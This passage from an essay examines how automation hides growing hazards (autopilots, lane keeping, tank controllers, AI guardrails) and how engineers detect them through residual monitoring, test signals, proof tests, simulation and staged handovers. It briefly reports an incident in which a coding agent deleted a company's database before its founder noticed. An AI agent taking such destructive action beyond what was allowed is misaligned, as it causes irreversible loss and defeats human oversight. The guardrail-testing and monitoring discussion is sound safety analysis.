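These findings are relevant to an argument that hiding a hazard can do more harm than leaving people to face it alone. The argument rests on the premises that the hazard grows while nobody sees it, that those exposed to it become less able to deal with it, and that the intermediary withdraws suddenly.

Let B be the expected harm from a hazard if nobody helps, R the harm if the intermediary exposes it abruptly, and w the chance that the intermediary withdraws during the hazard. If the intermediary prevents all harm as long as it stays, the expected harm with its help is wR. The help does net harm if

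wR > B, or equivalently w > B / R

| Harm from abrupt exposure, R | Chance of withdrawal above which help does net harm |
|---|---|
| 2B | 50% |
| 5B | 20% |
| 20B | 5% |
| 100B | 1% |

If abrupt exposure to a hazard is 20 times as harmful as facing it without an intermediary from the start, an intermediary that stays through 94 percent of hazards is worse than none.

The chance w is the chance that the intermediary withdraws at some point while the hazard lasts. If an intermediary has a 0.1 percent chance of withdrawing on any given day, it has a 9.5 percent chance of withdrawing within 100 days. With R = 20B, the help becomes harmful on average if the hazard stays hidden for 52 days. An intermediary that is very reliable from day to day can therefore still do harm if it removes people's reason to look for the hazard and repair it.

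The first premise, that hazards grow unseen, does not hold for every hazard. The leak in the tank grew while the controller hid it, but a stopped truck does not become more dangerous while another car hides it, although the following driver has less time to react. A more general objection is that people might discover the hazard late even without the intermediary, in which case R would be little larger than B.

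*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of experiments on detecting failures, found contradictory evidence on whether people detect failures better when they control a system by hand or when they monitor an automatic one. In one study, people who ran an engine-monitoring task by hand detected 70 percent of malfunctions, compared with less than 40 percent for those who watched an automatic system do it. But when 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft, they missed failures only in the part of the flight they were controlling by hand.

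The Norwegian trial is the best evidence against the second premise, that the exposed party becomes less able. After using the AI, doctors did about as well without it as they had before. The results with fractions also suggest that an aid need not weaken people who use it for hints instead of answers. But unchanged skill is not always enough, since the Air France copilots were unprepared for the situation whether or not their skills had declined. *Cockpit Automation*, a guide from the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, describes a loss of habit as well as of skill. Pilots who always fly with the autothrottle on can stop checking their speed, and then fail to notice large changes when it disconnects.

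Whether withdrawal is sudden, as the third premise assumes, depends mainly on design. A car can request a handover ten seconds ahead. Carr and colleagues found that agents whose safety filter disappeared gradually had far fewer violations afterwards than agents that lost it all at once. Saturation can also be gradual, as it was on China Airlines 006.

A sudden withdrawal is harder to avoid when the intermediary acts faster than a person can follow. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 reported incidents with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. In some incidents where the agent worked with little human involvement, the user's supervision had lapsed while the agent was still performing as expected. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's database, and the founder found out only afterwards. What a user could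 see, stop or undo depended on how much the agent did between points of human involvement, so users of the same model could differ in whether they had time to intervene. Because these are publicly reported failures, they cannot show how common such lapses are.

Aviation's long-run safety record is the main objection to the whole argument. Since the 1970s, airliners have become much more automated and fatal accidents per flight have become much rarer. Better engines, training and air traffic control have also contributed, so the trend does not measure the effect of automation alone. But SKYbrary credits automation with more precise control of the flight path and a lighter workload, and the record would be hard to explain if automation did more harm than good. Accident reports give a distorted view of w because they rarely cover flights on which the autopilot handled a fault without incident.

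Automation can reduce total harm while making a few hazards worse. Suppose there are 100 equally common hazards, each of which would cause one unit of harm without automation. For 99 of them, the automation withdraws 1 percent of the time, and abrupt exposure causes two units of harm. For the last one, it withdraws half the time, and exposure causes 20 units. Total expected harm falls from 100 units to about 12, an 88 percent reduction. But expected harm from the last hazard rises from one unit to 10, which is most of the harm that remains.

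Driver assistance has no comparable record to settle the question. According to NHTSA, Tesla mostly receives data only on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. Tesla may not learn of even a severe crash if the car's antenna is damaged or there is no mobile signal.

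## How to find a hazard while it is still hidden

Crash data record a hazard only after someone has met it. To find it earlier, an observer needs evidence that would look different if the hazard were absent. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds that a hazard is present by

P(observation | hazard) / P(observation | no hazard)

If a pump never lets the water rise, the bilge is dry whether or not the hull leaks, so even a thousand inspections of the bilge won't change the odds of a leak. But a leak makes the pump run longer, and would make the water rise if the owner switched the pump off for an hour. An observer can therefore look for a hidden hazard by measuring how much the intermediary is correcting, or by testing the system without it.

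### Comparing actual effort with expected effort

The tank's controller also lets in more water at busy hours, so a large correction alone is not a sign of trouble. The useful measure is the residual, which is the actual effort minus the effort a model of the healthy system predicts for the same conditions. In a healthy tank, the inflow should equal what the users draw, so the residual is the inflow minus the reading of a meter on the outlet.

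Single residuals are noisy, so engineers often add them up in a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives a common form:

S₀ = 0, and S_(k+1) = max(0, S_k + r_k − δ)

Here r_k is the latest residual and S_k is the running total. The allowance δ keeps the total from growing in a healthy system. When the total passes a threshold, the alarm sounds and the total resets to zero.

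Suppose the tank's operator takes a reading every minute, the noise in the residual has a standard deviation of 1 litre a second, and δ is 0.5. The table compares three thresholds for the leak described earlier, which grows by 0.1 litres a second each minute, and for a steady leak of 1 litre a second. The false-alarm times come from a standard approximation, and the detection times do not account for noise.

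| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Time to detect the growing leak | Time to detect the steady leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 13 days | 18 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10 | 98 days | 19 minutes | 20 minutes |

Doubling the threshold makes false alarms about 150 times rarer and delays detection of the growing leak by four minutes. The level gauge would show nothing for another four and a half hours.

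An alarm that reacted to single readings would need a limit of 4.34 litres a second to give false alarms as rarely as in the last row, and would take about 40 hours on average to catch the steady leak. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) uses CUSUM tests on an engine because they can find small faults without more false alarms, although detection takes longer.

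The method depends on an accurate model of the healthy system. If engineers fitted the tank's model to readings from a month when the leak was already open, the leak would count as normal, much as the calm under the Swiss franc's floor did in the banks' risk models. Frequent recalibration can also make a slow fault part of the model. The monitor also needs a correct measurement of the correction effort, which the one on the Sriwijaya aircraft lacked. Someone or something must then compare that measurement with the expected effort. The Delft pilots who missed a moving control column had the correction effort in front of them, but no figure for what it should have been.

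### Adding a small test signal

Suppose the tank has no outlet meter, and the controller is commanding an inflow of 25 litres a second. The inlet valve may be healthy and the users drawing 25 litres a second, or the valve may be worn, delivering only 80 percent of the commanded flow, and the users drawing 20. The tank's level is normal in both cases.

An operator can tell them apart by raising the target level by one centimetre, which takes 100 litres. The controller's extra commands add up to 100 litres if the valve is healthy and 125 if it is worn, because a fifth of the water commanded through the worn valve never arrives. The test works as long as demand holds steady for the few minutes it takes.

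Control engineers call this active fault detection. Kim, Raimondo and Braatz, in *Optimum Input Design for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, recommend it because feedback control can mask faults from a detection program that only monitors the system. Their method takes a model of each possible fault and computes the signal that would make the models' predictions differ most, while keeping the predicted output within safe limits. As late as 2012, Esna Ashari, Nikoukhah and Campbell, in *Effects of feedback on active fault detection*, described the effect of feedback on such tests as unexplored.

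*Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) describes a simulated system under feedback control that could not be reliably diagnosed without an added signal. With a small added signal, the program identified the right model after 400 time steps, and the outputs stayed close to their targets throughout.

Münster, Brøndt and colleagues (2026), in *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults*, measured how much a test signal helps detect very small faults. They simulated a chain of six masses joined by springs, with an ordinary load shaking it continuously, and weakened three of the springs by 0.5 percent. They set every method to give a false alarm in 5 percent of healthy runs.

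| Fault | Detected by watching only | Detected with a test signal |
|---|---|---|
| Three springs weakened, 3 seconds into a 16-second run | 62% | 100% |
| Three springs weakened, 8 seconds into the run | 36% | 99% |
| One unknown spring weakened, 3 seconds into the run, under a changing load | 15% | 68% |

The signal in the last column was weaker than the ordinary load, and the program replanned it at every step. When the three springs lost 5 percent of their stiffness instead of 0.5 percent, watching without a test signal found the fault every time, though somewhat later. The chain had no controller hiding the fault, so these figures show how much a test signal helps to find a fault amid noise, but not how much it would help when feedback hides the fault.

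A test signal also disturbs the system. *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) notes that such signals may interfere with holding a target or staying within safety limits. The method in *Active fault diagnosis by temporary destabilization* (2006) periodically changes the controller so that the system briefly becomes unstable if a fault has occurred. The growing swings are easy to detect, but they disturb a system that is already faulty. Testing an intermediary close to saturation carries a similar risk, because the test uses some of the little capacity it has left. A signal that is harmless to a healthy aircraft could have been too much for China Airlines 006 in the minute before its autopilot reached its limit.

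### Testing protection that has not had to act

A high-water alarm or an emergency valve may do nothing for years, so there is no correction effort to measure, and a broken one looks the same as a working one until somebody needs it. Engineers look for such latent failures with proof tests, in which they make the device operate at regular intervals.

Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that nobody would notice without a test, and T the time between tests. A failure occurs during an interval with a probability of about λT. It is equally likely at any moment, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average share of time in which the protection would not work is therefore

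unavailability ≈ λT / 2

*Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British workplace-safety regulator HSE, applies this to a valve that must close in an emergency. The valve has an illustrative rate of 0.016 dangerous failures a year, and the plant shuts down for a full test every four years. The valve's average unavailability is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032, so it would fail in about one emergency in 31. The chance of failure rises steadily between tests, reaching about 6 percent just before each one.

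Staff can also move the valve part of the way while the plant is running. Suppose they do this every three months, and that it would reveal faults that account for 0.009 of the 0.016 failures a year. The remaining 0.007 still wait for the shutdown:

0.009 × 0.25 / 2 + 0.007 × 4 / 2 ≈ 0.001 + 0.014 = 0.015

The partial test halves the unavailability. But even an hourly partial test could not bring it below 0.014, because moving the valve partway cannot show whether it closes fully.

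Full tests can miss failures too. In *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016) write that assuming a proof test reveals every failure is overly optimistic in many applications. The most realistic test would be to provoke the emergency itself, but that is often impractical or dangerous.

Testing can also take the protection out of service. If each test disables the valve for a time d while the plant keeps running, the total unavailability is about λT/2 + d/T, which is lowest when T = √(2d/λ). If tests last two hours and reveal every failure, the best interval for this valve is about two months. Weekly tests would make the total unavailability more than four times as high.

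The formula assumes that emergencies are much rarer than tests. Otherwise an emergency is likely to expose the failure before a test does, as happened with the autothrottle monitor on the Sriwijaya aircraft.

### Withdrawing the intermediary on purpose

If a server has never failed, engineers may not know that the programs around it cannot work without it. In chaos engineering, engineers cause failures in a live service to find such weaknesses before an accident exposes them. They may crash a server, fill a disk or disturb the network. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) lists the principles. Engineers predict how a failure should affect the service, choose failures that really occur, and cause them in the live system. They run the experiments continuously and automatically, and keep the side effects small.

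Older methods of injecting faults mostly used simulators and test systems, according to the review *Chaos Engineering* (2024). Injecting faults into the live system can reveal weaknesses that a test copy may not contain, because the copy is usually smaller and its workload artificial. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) mentions corrupted data, worse service for users and financial losses as risks of using the live system.

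Tests that cause one failure at a time will not find every weakness. The upset on Malaysia Airlines 124 took two failures with a restart between them. A unit with 16 sensors and processors has 120 possible pairs of failures, not counting variations in the restart or the type of failure.

Engineers have good reason to withdraw a language model's guardrail only in a copy of the system where the answers reach nobody and any tools the model can use are simulated. Unlike a server crash, a harmful answer cannot be reversed once a user has received it.

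The most useful requests for such a test are the blocked ones in the guardrail's log. In the earlier example, the guardrail blocked about 3,000 harmful requests a month. If the developers ran the unguarded model on a random 300 of these and it handled them all safely, the true failure rate on blocked requests would probably be below 1 percent. The 30 requests that got through could support only a much looser limit. Separating the guardrail's refusals from the model's, as Zhang and colleagues did, covers only requests that the guardrail let through.

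The log contains only what people sent while the guardrail was in place, and attackers might send different requests once it is gone. Replaying single requests also leaves out follow-up questions, which a user can use to get the rest of a partial answer. The test also produces harmful answers that the developers have to keep secure.

### Simulating what a car would have done

Developers of driverless cars cannot ask a safety driver to let a crash happen, but when the driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done. Waymo therefore simulated it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports the results for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel. The paper also covers 65,000 miles driven with nobody behind the wheel.

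For each takeover, the simulation started from the car's recorded position and speed. It fed the recorded sensor data to the software version the car had been running and calculated where the car would have gone. The researchers then checked whether that path overlapped with anyone else's recorded path.

An overlap in the simulation did not prove that there would have been a collision, because other people would have reacted to what the car did. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation, without the takeover, the car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind runs into it, because that car's driver never had to brake. In such cases the researchers replaced the other driver's recorded movement with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.

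| Outcome | All contacts | Severe enough to inflate an airbag |
|---|---|---|
| Actually happened | 18 | 3 |
| Simulated, if the operator had not taken over | 29 | 5 |

In two of the 29, the car made contact anyway, but less severely than in the simulation, so the operators completely prevented 27 contacts. One actual contact happened with no operator in the car, which leaves 46 of the 47 events that an operator could have prevented. By this estimate, the operators prevented 59 percent of those, and the cars would have had about 2.4 times as many contacts without them. Nearly all 47 events involved another road user making a mistake or breaking a traffic rule.

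Schwall and colleagues caution that the simulations are not definitive. In one of the 29, a car was driving the wrong way at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. Under a different assumption, the cars might not have collided. The model could also err in the other direction by treating a distracted driver as alert. It gave a single response to each situation, although people's responses vary. The model was also proprietary to Waymo, so outsiders could not rerun the analysis. The 6.1 million miles were too few to show how often serious injuries would occur.

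Most of Waymo's cars no longer carry a safety driver, but the method still matters for freeways, where the company is testing with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator that uses a video-generating AI model to produce the car's camera images and laser measurements. Engineers can change what the car did on a recorded drive and see, for example, whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. According to Waymo, the simulator stays realistic even when the new route differs so much from the original that older methods, which reconstruct the recorded scene, break down. The announcement includes no counts of takeovers or simulated contacts like those from 2020.

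A simulator trained on driving records can miss the hazards it is meant to reveal. Drivers and safety operators resolve most dangerous situations, so almost all of those in ordinary driving data end well. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested the effect on two existing academic simulators, Vista and GEM. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave each simulator the scene half a second before a real crash, in 100 recorded cases. Vista generated a collision in 9 cases and GEM in 12. Often the simulated car left the path the researchers had specified, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. A developer who used such a simulator to check whether takeovers had been necessary would conclude that almost none were.

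The researchers then trained a simulator on real accident videos as well as routine driving, and it generated a collision in 86 of the 100 cases. It also invented collisions in 8 percent of similar but uneventful clips, compared with 2 percent for the two older simulators. The study did not test Waymo's simulator, whose underlying model was trained on a much broader range of videos. But broader training may not be enough. Philip Koopman, the safety expert who commented on the San Francisco stall, pointed out in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) that even the best simulators cannot anticipate every random hazard.

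### Why counting takeovers misleads

Counting takeovers, which the industry calls disengagements, would be much easier, and California required companies to report them every year from 2014. But a low rate per mile is weak evidence of a good car, because a takeover shows only that a person stepped in. Simulations from 2020 suggest that takeovers rarely prevent a crash. Schwall and colleagues found no contact after more than 99.9 percent of disengagements, which implies at least 27,000 disengagements for the 27 contacts prevented. Their total is broader than California's because they counted every disengagement, including routine ones.

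Two invented companies show how far the count can mislead.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per 100,000 miles | 200 | 20 |
| Takeovers that prevented a crash | 2 | 10 |

If the operators missed nothing, then without operators Company B's cars would crash five times as often as Company A's. Company A looks ten times worse only because its operators are more cautious.

The number of takeovers can also change even if the cars stay the same. A company can reduce it by telling operators to wait longer before they take over, which makes testing more dangerous. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns of this kind of incentive to improve the rate instead of safety. It adds that people's ability to supervise changes as the cars improve, so a falling rate may partly reflect less effective supervision.

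Disengagement rates are also hard to compare between companies. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that companies choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so a rate reflects the test conditions as well as the car. They see comparing these rates as an example of a general mistake in judging AI systems, which is to use records collected for monitoring as if they were designed for comparison. The California DMV, which published the reports, states in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that they are not designed for comparing companies. The reports also left out simulation, testing in other states, and cars operating under a deployment permit.

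California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency dropped disengagement reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. Those who proposed the change argued that it would spare companies from reporting routine events.

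The new count should include far fewer harmless takeovers, but it can also leave out important ones. An operator who takes over because the car is about to misjudge a gap may prevent a crash even though nothing has malfunctioned. That takeover was one entry among thousands under the old rules, but the company may not have to report it now.

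## How to design the intermediary and its withdrawal

Detecting a hidden hazard helps only if someone can act on it in time. Designers can make the intermediary warn earlier, withdraw more slowly or hide less of the hazard. They can also limit the damage its withdrawal could do.

### Warning before an autopilot reaches its limit

The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) explains how manufacturers can show that an autopilot meets American safety rules. It describes cases in which an autopilot worked normally at the limit of its authority, the most control it may apply, while the crew was unaware of the danger. It therefore recommends an alert before the autopilot disconnects, which it calls "bark before bite". The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness During Autopilot Operation* traces this guidance to a 2001 policy statement.

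Manufacturers should consider an alert when the autopilot holds a sustained roll command, which may mean it is compensating for uneven ice, fuel or thrust. They should also consider alerts for a sustained pitch command and for a bank or pitch angle beyond the autopilot's normal limits. The alert should leave the crew time to take hold of the controls and disconnect the autopilot themselves. Until then, the FAA prefers the autopilot to stay on, because it may be helping a great deal.

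The accident records show how much warning such an alert might have given. On China Airlines 006, the control wheel reached about 20° some 38 seconds before the autopilot hit its limit and 105 seconds before the captain disconnected it. On Sriwijaya Air 182, the wheel was at 19° up to 25 seconds before the autopilot disconnected. Both crews would have had time to look at the attitude display, though an alert cannot ensure that a pilot looks there or responds correctly.

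The threshold is hard to set because the wheel also moves in ordinary turns and gusts. Requiring the command to last several seconds would remove many false alarms but delay the warning. The alert can also fail unnoticed. The Sriwijaya aircraft already had a monitor for this kind of imbalance, but a faulty signal kept it from acting in time. The FAA's guidance concerns the approval of designs, so it does not by itself change older aircraft.

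### A proposal to make the autopilot wait for an answer

Air France 447's autopilot lost its speed readings abruptly, so there was no growing correction to warn about. Geiselman, Johnson and colleagues studied that accident and the crash of Colgan Air 3407 near Buffalo in the same year. *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013) summarises their proposal that an autopilot should hand over control as a human pilot does. It would warn the crew before disconnecting, and a pilot would confirm having control.

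They also wanted "context-aware" displays, which would take account of what the aircraft was supposed to be doing. In an example from AVweb's *Autopilot Automation*, a crew switches the autopilot from following a programmed route to holding a heading and forgets to switch it back. The map still shows the route, so the mistake is easy to miss. A context-aware display would show where the autopilot was actually going to fly.

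The proposal seems to have had little effect on American rules. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), issued a year later and still active, calls for a warning after every disconnection, but explicitly does not call for one beforehand unless the aircraft could move sharply when the autopilot lets go. Pressing the disconnect button silences the warning and confirms that somebody heard it, but by then nobody may have been flying for several seconds. Some manufacturers of autopilots for small aircraft had adopted part of the display idea by the time AVweb spoke to them. Avidyne's autopilot, for example, drew a heading differently from a programmed route.

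Waiting for an answer before handing over control can be impractical. To warn the Air France crew first, the autopilot would have had to keep flying without reliable speed readings. It might have done this for a few seconds by holding pitch and thrust steady, but an autopilot that keeps flying on bad data can also cause an upset, as happened on Malaysia Airlines 124. An aircraft also cannot stop and wait if no pilot answers.

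### Ten seconds to take over a car

Road regulators have gone further, because a car can stop. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, sets out a staged handover. The car first issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre and stops in the safest place it can reach.

| Seconds since the request | What the car does |
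|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps driving, alerts the driver and suspends videos and other activities on its screens |
| 4 at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and adds vibration or another physical signal |
| 10 at the earliest | Switches on its hazard lights and starts to stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared |
| After stopping | Switches the system off and stays put until someone drives it away |

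At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at that rate of braking, so the whole sequence takes at least 19 seconds and 524 metres. For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. After a severe failure, the car may start braking at once.

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds and slightly above the eight or nine at which the Delft drivers seemed to do best. Some drivers will need longer, but the car does not depend on them to stop. The remaining danger is to other people, because a car stopped in its lane is an obstacle that the vehicle behind it may hide from the one after that. Systems approved for more than 60 km/h must therefore be able to change lanes while stopping, to reach a hard shoulder if there is one.

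The regulation also limits how control can pass back to the driver. Taking the wheel when asked is enough to regain control only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking where he or she is looking. This is close to the acknowledgement that Geiselman and colleagues wanted. When the system switches off, the car may not automatically switch to another function that steers or controls speed. That rule would prevent the situation behind 55 of the Tesla crashes, in which turning the wheel switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on.

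A staged handover does not help when the car ahead swerves away from a stopped truck, because the driver has far less than ten seconds to take over. The regulation requires the system itself to brake or swerve in an emergency and forbids it to switch off in response to a difficult situation.

Most cars on sale have only driver assistance, and the driver remains responsible. Under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers these systems, a system that detects that it is approaching one of its limits must notify the driver "with appropriate lead time". If the car starts to drift out of its lane at such a limit, the system must avoid a sudden loss of steering support. After a failure, it must reduce its help gradually if that is safe. The learning agents whose safety filter faded out also did far better than those that lost it at once, but they had thousands of attempts to adapt, while a driver has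 only one.

These duties depend on the system detecting its own limits. If it cannot detect one, the manufacturer must document this and justify why the system is still safe. Ford did not expect its sensors to identify a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night, so a car like those in the two BlueCruise crashes could not have warned that it was about to miss one. A limit of that kind has to restrict where and how fast the system may operate.

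### Rules adopted in 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum approved global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their cars drive at least as well as a competent human driver and must keep monitoring them after sale. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT, says that a system that relies on a person to take over must check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

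The new Regulation No. 185, one half of the package, is not yet in force. A treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The earliest it could take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, the new rules rely less on fixed tests and more on reports from cars in use and the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from No. 157, including its timings. This gives manufacturers room to fit the warning to the situation, which is sensible because takeover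 times vary widely, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a particular car gives its driver enough time.

China has also issued mandatory standards for automated driving. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that required a car to be able to change lanes and stop out of the way of traffic when its user could not take over. The final standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles*, and also covers remote assistance, TechNode reports. A requirement to stop out of the way of traffic would address the problem in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars waited for remote staff at intersections whose traffic lights were out.

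A separate Chinese standard for driver assistance applies from 1 January 2027, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. China Services Info's *Draft standards for driver assistance tech a milestone* describes an unusual penalty in the draft. If the driver stopped paying attention and the car had to step in, the system would stay off for at least 30 minutes, and the driver would have to practise driving without it.

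### Showing people what the intermediary hides

Control columns that move with the autopilot let pilots see and feel its corrections. In the Delft experiment, pilots who held the column noticed the icing sooner, though they may have been more careful to begin with. The design causes no false alarms because it makes no sound. But China Airlines 006 and Sriwijaya Air 182 both had moving controls, and the movement did not prevent either accident. One captain did not look at the wheel, and the other probably misread it. Moving controls are therefore useful alongside an alert but should not replace it.

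A driver cannot see a hazard hidden by the car ahead, but that car could transmit information about it. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has specified a message in which a vehicle lists the objects its sensors detect. A following driver could then learn about a stopped truck before the car ahead moved aside. At motorway speeds, a two-second gap is much shorter than a careful driver's stopping distance, so the earlier warning could prevent a crash.

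The benefit grows slowly as vehicles adopt the equipment, because both the sender and the receiver need it. If 30 percent of vehicles have it, both the leader and the follower are equipped in only 9 percent of pairs. If the stopped vehicle can also send a warning, the follower receives a message in about 15 percent of cases. A faulty or malicious message could make a car brake unnecessarily, so a follower might respond to an unconfirmed message only by increasing its gap.

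The equivalent for a guardrail is to send a sample of the blocked inputs to the team that maintains the model, which otherwise sees almost none of them. The team can then train and test the model on the requests it would face without the guardrail. Those requests may contain personal data or dangerous material, so access to the sample needs to be restricted. Where staff correct a machine's errors, the easiest record to collect is the one the correction itself produces. When a clerk retypes a misread address, the software already has both the wrong version and the right one, and only has to keep them. This avoids relying on reports from people who, like the nurses Tucker and Edmondson observed, rarely have time to write them.

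### Limiting speed to what the system can see

Regulation No. 157 ties a car's maximum speed to how far ahead it can reliably detect objects. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it may operate. This can be very restrictive. The Ford in Philadelphia registered the nearer stopped car from 49 feet (15 metres). Even if its brakes had reached full strength within half a second, it could have stopped in that distance from no more than about 42 km/h (26 mph).

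The gap to the vehicle in front also matters. At 60 km/h, the regulation requires at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, which is just enough for a car with that half-second delay to stop even if the leader was about to hit the obstacle. Above 60 km/h, national rules on following distance apply. At 130 km/h, a careful human driver needs 61 metres between the leader and the obstacle with a two-second gap, but 25 metres with a three-second gap. If every driver kept a three-second gap, however, the lane would carry about a third fewer cars. For driver assistance, Regulation No. 171 requires only that the system display the headway setting or notify the driver when it is below two seconds.

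### Stopping the service when a guardrail fails

If a guardrail fails, the operator can let requests go straight to the model, which engineers call failing open, or refuse them all, which they call failing closed. In the earlier example, the service receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If the guardrail is down for eight hours and the service fails open, about 33 harmful requests reach the model, compared with fewer than one normally. If the service fails closed, about 3,300 harmless requests go unanswered.

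Whether to fail closed during a guardrail outage depends on how the model behaves without the guardrail. If it would mishandle 10 percent of the harmful requests, failing closed turns away about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. That is worthwhile if the answer could help someone make a weapon, but not if it would merely be rude. If attackers noticed the outage and sent ten times as many harmful requests, the ratio would fall to about 100 to one. An operator who has never tested the model without its guardrail cannot make this calculation. A compromise is to keep answering ordinary questions but switch off the model's riskier abilities, such as running code or sending messages.

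Stopping a system when its intermediary withdraws is safe only if the stopped system creates no hazard of its own. Websites that bypassed Cloudflare during its outage could have stayed offline and lost business instead, but when Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco, they blocked emergency crews.

### Scheduled work without the help

Airlines can have pilots fly some approaches by hand, and clinics can switch off their AI on certain days. This might preserve skill, and it lets them measure unassisted performance. Any harm depends on how much the help was contributing. In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced doctors' detection rate was about 3 percentage points lower after the AI's removal, so doing one examination in ten without it would lower their overall rate by about 0.3 points. The experienced doctors did no better with AI, so the practice would not have measurably harmed their patients.

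The evidence that such practice works is indirect. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. But Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 airline pilots and found less precise hand flying among those with less practice, such as long-haul crews, who make fewer landings.

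Neither study assigned pilots a schedule of manual practice, so neither can show how much practice is enough. Together they suggest that flying a routine approach by hand in good weather preserves the skill that fades least. The Air France copilots needed to recognise unreliable speed readings and fly by hand at high altitude. Airlines can safely teach these skills only in a simulator. Practice should therefore include diagnosing a failure as well as flying the aircraft during one.

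### Hiding a fault on purpose

Some engineers design intermediaries to mask faults as completely as possible. Thomas Steffen, Jan Lunze and Jan Richter developed this approach, called fault-hiding control, in the 2000s, and Richter described it at length in *Reconfigurable Control of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2011). When part of a machine, or plant, fails, engineers usually redesign its controller. Fault-hiding control instead keeps the controller unchanged and inserts a block between it and the faulty plant. The block translates the controller's commands into ones the damaged plant can carry out, and adjusts the measurements sent back to the controller to resemble those from a healthy plant.

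If the fault is in an actuator, a part such as a valve or motor that carries out commands, the block is a virtual actuator. Let x be the plant's state, u the controller's command and y the measurement. A healthy plant follows

ẋ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

where ẋ is the rate at which x changes. The fault replaces B, the effect of the commands, with B_f. The virtual actuator keeps a running estimate, x_Δ, of the difference between where a healthy plant would be and where the faulty one is. It sends the plant the command u_f and gives the controller the measurement y_c:

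u_f = Mx_Δ + Nu

y_c = Cx_f + Cx_Δ

ẋ_Δ = (A − B_f M)x_Δ + (B − B_f N)u

Here x_f is the state of the faulty plant, which follows ẋ_f = Ax_f + B_f u_f. Adding the two rates of change cancels every term that contains M or N:

ẋ_f + ẋ_Δ = A(x_f + x_Δ) + Bu

This is the healthy plant's equation, so the controller cannot detect the fault. Engineers choose M to keep the difference x_Δ from growing without limit, which is possible only if the remaining actuators can still stabilise the plant. They choose N to pass on as much of each command's intended effect as the remaining actuators allow.

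The worn valve on the water tank is a simple case. It delivers 80 percent of the commanded flow, so the virtual actuator multiplies each command by 1.25. When the controller commands 25 litres a second, the virtual actuator commands 31.25 and the valve delivers 25. The difference x_Δ stays at zero.

The worn valve still accepts commands of up to 50 litres a second but now delivers at most 40, while the controller operates as if 50 were available. With the growing leak from the earlier example, the tank would reach saturation after 200 minutes instead of 300. Someone monitoring the controller's commands would see no sign of the wear, because the extra effort appears only on the valve's side of the block.

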